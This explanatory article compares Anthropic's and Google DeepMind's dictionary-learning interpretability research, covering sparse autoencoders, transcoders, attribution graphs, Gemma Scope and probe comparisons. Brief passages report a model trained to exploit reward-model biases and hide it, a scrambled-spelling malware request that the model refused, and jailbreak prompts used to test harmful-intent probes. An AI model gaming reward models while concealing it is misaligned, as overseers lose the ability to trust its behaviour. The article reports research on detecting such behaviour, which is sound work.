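# Interpretability research at Google DeepMind and Anthropic compared

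## What is dictionary learning, and how did both teams come to use it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Two of the best-known teams are at Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and the freely downloadable Gemma models. From 2023 to 2025, both teams put much of their effort into dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders, and each built on what the other published.

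Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, previously worked at Anthropic with co-founder Chris Olah on a research programme called Transformer Circuits. He then did independent research and joined DeepMind in early 2023. Shortly before joining, he told the podcast AXRP that interpretability work resembles recovering the source code of a compiled program, and that he wanted to know which algorithms a network runs. The field was still small in April 2024, when Anthropic counted 17 people on its interpretability team and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs worldwide.

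### Features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

In some layers of a model, each number in an activation is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Most neurons do not stand for one concept, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

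Anthropic explains such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature, which may involve many neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more features if they overlap slightly.

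Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to draw. They trained it to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

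Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbours. The network can tolerate this as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues openly acknowledged that they knew little about whether real language models behave the same way.

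If concepts are directions, a researcher can look for them one by one. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from activations to change the model's behaviour. Both usually require choosing the concept in advance and collecting examples of it. Dictionary learning instead looks for a large set of features, without anyone choosing the concepts first, such that a few of them added together approximate any activation. This requires working out a coefficient for each of thousands of features from a few hundred numbers, which is feasible only because nearly all the coefficients are zero.

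### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does approximate dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose it over more powerful algorithms because it can handle billions of activations, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

The SAE takes in an activation x and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i by multiplying x with a learned vector wᵢ, adding a learned offset bᵢ and replacing any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

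fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code. It is usually much longer than x, but almost every entry is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features, each with its own direction dᵢ, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these vectors and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over a huge sample of activations:

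‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and none would need to mean anything. The directions dᵢ have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Training uses no human labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to say what they have in common.

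### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

For the October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. One feature in that dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron tracked Arabic script nearly as well.

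One good example is little evidence about the other 4,095 features, so one author scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated weak activations as well as strong ones, since many neurons look interpretable when judged only by their strongest activations. The median feature scored 12 on a rubric where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a guess about what it represented. The team then had Claude write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict which tokens the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

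The team also held single features at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched each feature's label. This is meaningful evidence that the rest of the model uses the features. SAE training doesn't guarantee that, because it uses only the activations and never the model's output.

It was harder to say how much of the layer the features explained. When the team substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the real activations, the model kept 79% of the predictive benefit that the layer normally provides. Bricken and colleagues warned against relying on that number, because each further percentage point probably takes many more features than the last. They also had no reliable test of whether a dictionary was good, and they found that features split as the dictionary grows. A single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three when the dictionary went from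 512 features to 4,096, and more again at 16,384. This makes it unclear whether there is a correct number of features.

Anthropic invited Nanda and other outside researchers to comment. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, confirmed the core results and published the trained SAEs with a tutorial. Oddly, more than half of his features were almost never active, and nearly all of these pointed in the same direction in the encoder.

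It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. The dead share was 35% in the middle SAE and 2% in the smallest.

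To judge the features, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well passages matched a feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations matched their labels well, and weak ones less so. The team had chosen these four because they were easy to describe, so a second test, on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, is stronger evidence. In that test, the features were clearly more interpretable than the neurons on average. Failures to activate when the concept is present are the main concern for anyone hoping to use a feature as an alarm, but the team had much more trouble measuring them.

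The bridge feature also responded to sentences about the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic's team examined a feature for errors in code more closely. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence, and it also responded to division by zero. Setting it to a high value made the model print an error message for a correct program, while a strongly negative value made it give the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. Other features made Claude flatter the user or write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

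Templeton and colleagues compared a few of these features with probes and steering vectors built from the same handful of prompts. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. They acknowledged that the comparison was narrow, since researchers normally train probes on a proper dataset. They left open whether the features' advantage would matter in practice, which DeepMind's team later tested.

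The paper is frank about its other limits:

- A feature for deception shows that the model represents deception, which any model trained on human stories will do. It does not show that the model deceives anyone.
- The dictionaries were probably missing most of the features, by orders of magnitude. Finding all of them with the same method would take more computing power than training Claude had taken.
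- The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, and nobody knew how well either tracks what researchers want, which is a true account of the model.
- Some features are probably spread over several layers, where an SAE on one layer cannot capture them whole. Anthropic returned to this problem in *Circuit Tracing* with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation.

### Shrinkage, and DeepMind's two repairs

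Templeton and colleagues also listed a flaw in the loss itself as a limitation, citing work by DeepMind. The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active features low, but it increases with their strength. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by slightly underestimating the strength of every active feature, a problem researchers call shrinkage.

Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 1, with a decoder direction of length 1 and λ = 0.2. If the SAE outputs strength a, the loss is (1 − a)² + 0.2a. The correct value, a = 1, gives a loss of 0.2. Setting the slope −2(1 − a) + 0.2 to zero gives a = 0.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training settles on 0.9. The penalty subtracts the same λ/2, here 0.1, from other strengths too, so weak features shrink by a larger fraction. A feature at 0.3, for example, comes out at 0.2, a third too low. Scaling the strengths back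 up afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because the SAE may also have learned worse directions under the distorted loss.

DeepMind published its first fix in April 2024. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues observed that the encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE has a separate path for each task. One path outputs a 0 or a 1 for every feature, the other outputs a strength, and the SAE multiplies the two. The penalty applies only to the detection path. An extra loss term trains that path's raw values to give a decent reconstruction on their own, so that the path learns to detect features that matter.

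The team tested the design on three models, the largest of which was Gemma 7B. They compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs whose dictionaries were 50% larger, to make up for the extra computation that gating needs. In typical settings, Gated SAEs reached similar fidelity with half as many active features, and the shrinkage disappeared. People who rated features without knowing which kind of SAE they came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. The Gated features scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

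The second repair, in July 2024, was simpler. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) went back to a single encoder and replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The paper also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features, known as L0.

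In the example, the penalty for an active feature is now 0.2 whatever its strength, so the loss is (1 − a)² + 0.2, which is lowest at exactly a = 1. Switching the feature off would leave an error of 1, so it stays on. Switching off a feature whose true strength is 0.4 would leave an error of only 0.16, less than the penalty, so it goes to zero. The threshold is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.

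A threshold also deals with interference. In the pentagon, an inactive feature can register at 0.31 because its neighbour is active. An ordinary SAE can suppress that false reading only by lowering the feature's offset by 0.31, which also reduces a true reading of 1 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.45 removes the false reading and leaves the true reading at 1.

Nobody had trained on the count before because a count changes in jumps. Training follows the slope of the loss, and for any single activation, a tiny change in the threshold nearly always leaves the loss unchanged. Averaged over many activations, though, the loss changes smoothly, because raising the threshold switches off the readings just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated that average slope from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

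On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity. They matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Under 0.06% of features were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. DeepMind used the JumpReLU design for Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs.

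### Borrowing in both directions

DeepMind's work started from Anthropic's. The Gated paper set out to improve the ordinary SAE described in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and took the equations for it from there. DeepMind also borrowed Anthropic's way of publishing. Anthropic's team posts regular notes on unfinished work, and its *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's team posted its first progress update shortly before the Gated paper, crediting those notes as the inspiration and making the same request in nearly the same words.

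The update also reported the team's tests of Anthropic's latest suggestions. One was "ghost grads", an extra loss term meant to revive dead features. It did worse than the older method of resetting dead features during training, until DeepMind's researchers scaled the term by the share of features that were dead. Even then, they saw no strong reason to switch. They kept one optimiser setting from a batch of tips that Anthropic had published in February. They had more success with a later Anthropic idea, a version of the L1 penalty that weights each feature's strength by the length of its direction. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues retrained Gated SAEs with this penalty for the JumpReLU comparison, they no longer needed to reset dead features.

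By January 2025, Anthropic was also borrowing from DeepMind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described the team's new training recipe, which used JumpReLU in the encoder, and acknowledged the source: "Our setup uses techniques from Rajamanoharan et al (2024)."

Anthropic uses the slope estimate to adjust every part of the SAE, whereas DeepMind uses it to adjust only the thresholds. Anthropic also replaces the count with a tanh penalty, which rises with a feature's strength and then levels off, so that a strong feature is penalized hardly more than a moderate one. The team had tried a tanh penalty in 2024, before it adopted JumpReLU, and found that the penalty made features less interpretable for reasons the team could not explain. Anthropic adds a further small penalty on inactive features, which helps keep them from dying.

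The changes seem to have made the method easier to use. In a 2025 forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, an outside researcher wrote that DeepMind's original method needed around 2 billion training tokens and looked broken for much of the run. Anthropic's variant behaved like an ordinary SAE from the start, and the researcher's group added it to SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs.

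## What did each team build with the method, and can outsiders check it?

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model. To explain how the model computed them, researchers also need to know which earlier features led to them. Anthropic built tools to trace those connections and applied them to Claude. DeepMind trained SAEs for its Gemma models and published them for other researchers to use.

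### Transcoders

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers use neurons to process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read from.

SAE features before an MLP layer are hard to connect with those after it, because a feature usually involves many neurons and a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Researchers can measure how one feature affects another on a single prompt, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

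Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this with the transcoder, an idea that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had suggested but not pursued. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an ordinary SAE, but it takes in the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. It therefore learns to imitate the layer with only a few active features. If transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the direct effect of feature i on feature j in a later layer, for the same token, is

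fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and wⱼ is the encoder vector of feature j. The strength fᵢ changes from prompt to prompt, but dᵢ · wⱼ is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the transcoders alone. If it is 0.5 and feature i has strength 4, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature j. The same calculation shows which tokens feed a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess that it responded to Polish surnames before they had looked at any text.

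This would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 of each from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The largest model they tried, with 1.4 billion parameters, was far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

### Anthropic's replacement model

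In March 2025, Anthropic applied a version of the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. *Circuit Tracing* describes the tool, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the feature strengths there are

f(k) = JumpReLU(W(k) x(k))

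and the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) contains the directions that features at layer k write into layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the tanh sparsity penalty that Anthropic also uses for its SAEs. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

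The extra connections make the results shorter. When the team gave its models the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. However, if the original model builds up the concept step by step, the shorter account is wrong about how it works.

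The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but uses the cross-layer transcoder in place of its MLP layers. Anthropic built one from an 18-layer research model and tested it on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' most likely next tokens matched on 50% of these prompts.

The replacement model differs from the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide, so the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt it studies. This version adds the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original run, so its output matches the original's exactly. The match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

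In the local model, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, which the team calculates in essentially the same way as Dunefsky and colleagues. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the graph. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

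### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the longer one:

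1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital, which the team labelled "say a capital".
3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin" features, which made "Austin" the likely next word.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by suppressing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals.

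In the most convincing test, the team replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, made a second graph and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on such changes in the output than on changes in other features, because their procedure guarantees some of the feature changes.

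Using the same approach, the team found evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line. Asked to continue a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined.

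For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two main kinds of route. One computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. They warned against reading too much into this, because suppressing the 9 gave 91 and not 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6.

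Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a model's answers during training. One feature for these biases was active on all 100 test prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without the format. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This suggests that attribution graphs could help uncover a hidden goal, although the researchers already knew the goal in this case.

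### Where the graphs fail

All of these examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms are one reason. When the team used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could see the features behind the refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

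Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specific features.

The replacement model may also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. To test this, the team made the same change inside both models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries made the differences slightly worse, so scaling up alone probably won't solve this problem.

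The most important gap in the original graphs was that they did not explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July. An attention head scores each earlier token by combining that token's activation with the current one's. If both activations are sums of features, the score is mostly a sum over pairs of features:

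score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are feature strengths on the current and earlier tokens, and W is specific to the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. For the Sally prompt, these pairs included features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed these features from the earlier "Sally" for only the relevant heads, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead.

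The new method uses SAEs on the residual stream, whereas the earlier graphs used transcoders. As a result, influences through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. The method also has no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend to the other tokens.

### Gemma Scope

DeepMind's team focused on tools for other people to use. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued that the cost of training SAEs was holding back research outside industry, and that many existing SAEs for modern models had been trained on proprietary ones. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) said the team wanted Gemma 2 to become the best model family for open interpretability research.

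The second release, in December 2025, was much larger. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base version and a chat version. Each layer has 12 SAEs, one for each combination of three positions, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. The eight transcoders per layer come in the same sizes and sparsity levels, with and without a "skip connection" that handles the linear part of the layer's computation.

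| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| SAEs | More than 400 in the main release; more than 2,000 counting different sparsity levels | 12 per layer for every model, plus extra ones at four layers |
| Transcoders | One set, for Gemma 2 2B | 8 per layer for every model, plus extra ones at four layers |
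| Tools spanning several layers | None | Cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B; crosscoders, which rebuild activations at four layers together, for every model |
| Chat versions | Some SAEs for 9B | All sizes |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

By then, the team had cut back its own research on SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges this but adds, "we still hope these will serve as a useful tool for the community". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons for the new release. Outside researchers had done good work with the first one, and there had been a surge of interest in tracing circuits, including Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders. The team was still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour, but less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE.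 The paper's list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simpler methods.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement, researchers had used the original Gemma Scope to study hallucinations, uncover information hidden in a model and train safer models. Its transcoders also became part of the first public tool for making attribution graphs.

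### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's studies show that the method can find something in a model in public use. The company published interactive versions of its graphs, so outside researchers can explore them and dispute the labels. But without Haiku's parameters or the trained transcoder, nobody outside Anthropic can try a new prompt or repeat the California swap. The lack of outside testing matters more than usual because Anthropic's team chose which examples to publish.

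Anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on Gemma. But Gemma models are weaker, so they may lack the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Anthropic found that Haiku's features were often more abstract than those of its 18-layer model. Gemma Scope 2 also provides full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so anyone who wants to copy Anthropic's method exactly on a larger Gemma 3 model has to train their own.

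Both companies do some interpretability work that outsiders can check and some that they can't. Outsiders can't repeat DeepMind's internal studies of Gemini models, just as they can't repeat Anthropic's internal work. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version. The library initially supported Gemma 2 2B, for which it used DeepMind's transcoders, and a small Llama model from Meta.

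The two teams' work has continued to overlap. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced an attention-aware version of circuit tracing in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page now offers Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 alongside an attention viewer by Anthropic researchers.

### The joint study

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint assessment of the method, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had rebuilt the tools and reproduced many of the original findings. For example, on a version of the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B also activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and it had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to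 be a quirk of Haiku or of Anthropic's software. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that findings on small models were often less exciting.

They also compared designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders usually beat separate transcoders for each layer, even with the same number of parameters, but not by a huge margin. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error without improving the graphs, although they helped somewhat on a Llama model. McDougall and colleagues later found that skip connections helped on Gemma 3 1B and recommended them, so the best design may depend on the model.

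Some failures were more serious than missing features. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits, such as 6 and 9, but no helix. Transcoder training rewards accurate predictions and sparse features, but not preserving the shape of the original representation. A graph can therefore predict the right answers while missing the simpler structure behind them.

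Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, the researchers couldn't trace the important steps because of error terms.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how this can mislead. It used a task that earlier researchers had partly explained, in which GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to predict a later year. The earlier work had found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's transcoder found relevant features without guidance on what to look for, but they behaved differently from those neurons. One affected the prediction only for starting years from 6 to 14. The most influential feature for the answer "18"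 favoured large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. This may be partly because Goodfire selected its features using only the 1711 prompt.

Nanda and Lindsey, one from each team, wrote parts of the joint study together and largely agreed on the method's role. With Tom McGrath of Goodfire, they described attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions or linear probes. They compared this to biology, where careful observation often comes before a theory. They also noted that researchers had discovered many important facts about language models just by observing the models' behavior, and encouraged the field to focus more on getting practical insights from existing tools.

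In a section on future work, Nanda and Lindsey listed ways to come up with hypotheses using fewer resources, such as reading a model's written reasoning, running many probes automatically, or trying a well-chosen set of prompts. They did not claim that attribution graphs were better than these. They suggested comparing the tools by giving researchers models with secret knowledge or strange behaviours and measuring how long the researchers take to reach a correct explanation with each one.

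## Why did DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and how did Anthropic's researchers answer?

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features. Better reconstruction did not show whether those features were the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts to compare them with.

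In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as detecting when a model is only pretending to be well behaved, they should already make possible something that simpler methods don't. In their test, ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs. The team said it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

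### The harmful-intent test

The task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful, regardless of how the model responds. This is harder when the prompt contains a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training.

Smith and colleagues thought SAEs might have an advantage here. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it is trained on. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

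For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added four jailbreaks, most of them role-play instructions. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a harmful text contained. The unfamiliar test set drew on other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

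The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

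The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, so the team trained them further on real chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

SAEs also lose some of the relevant information. A linear probe the team trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar set than a probe trained on the original activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, the gap was less than 0.003.

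SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that doing so slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

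DeepMind's team was not certain why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. Alternatively, the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix.

The team called the result disheartening but said it did not justify a change of direction by itself. Other researchers had reported similar disappointments when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most successes involved niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They planned instead to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAEs if somebody made real progress on the method's main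 flaws.

### A test on 113 datasets

One of the other disappointing results came from a much broader study. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

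Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing between methods. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and then scored it on another. They did this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and a small neural network, and again with SAE probes added. When data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

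SAE probes might still be useful when an ordinary probe has trouble learning, so the researchers tried four harder conditions:

- as few as two training examples
- one answer making up as little as 5% of the examples
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example in language

SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of them. In one failure, a feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, whereas Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature worked across languages.

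Anthropic's researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest value in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The team then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information across tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%.

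Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This was the most awkward finding for DeepMind's earlier work, because better reconstruction had brought little or no improvement on these tasks.

SAEs did better at finding bad data. One feature picked out ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. Logistic regression could find such errors too, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

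### What did the probing test measure?

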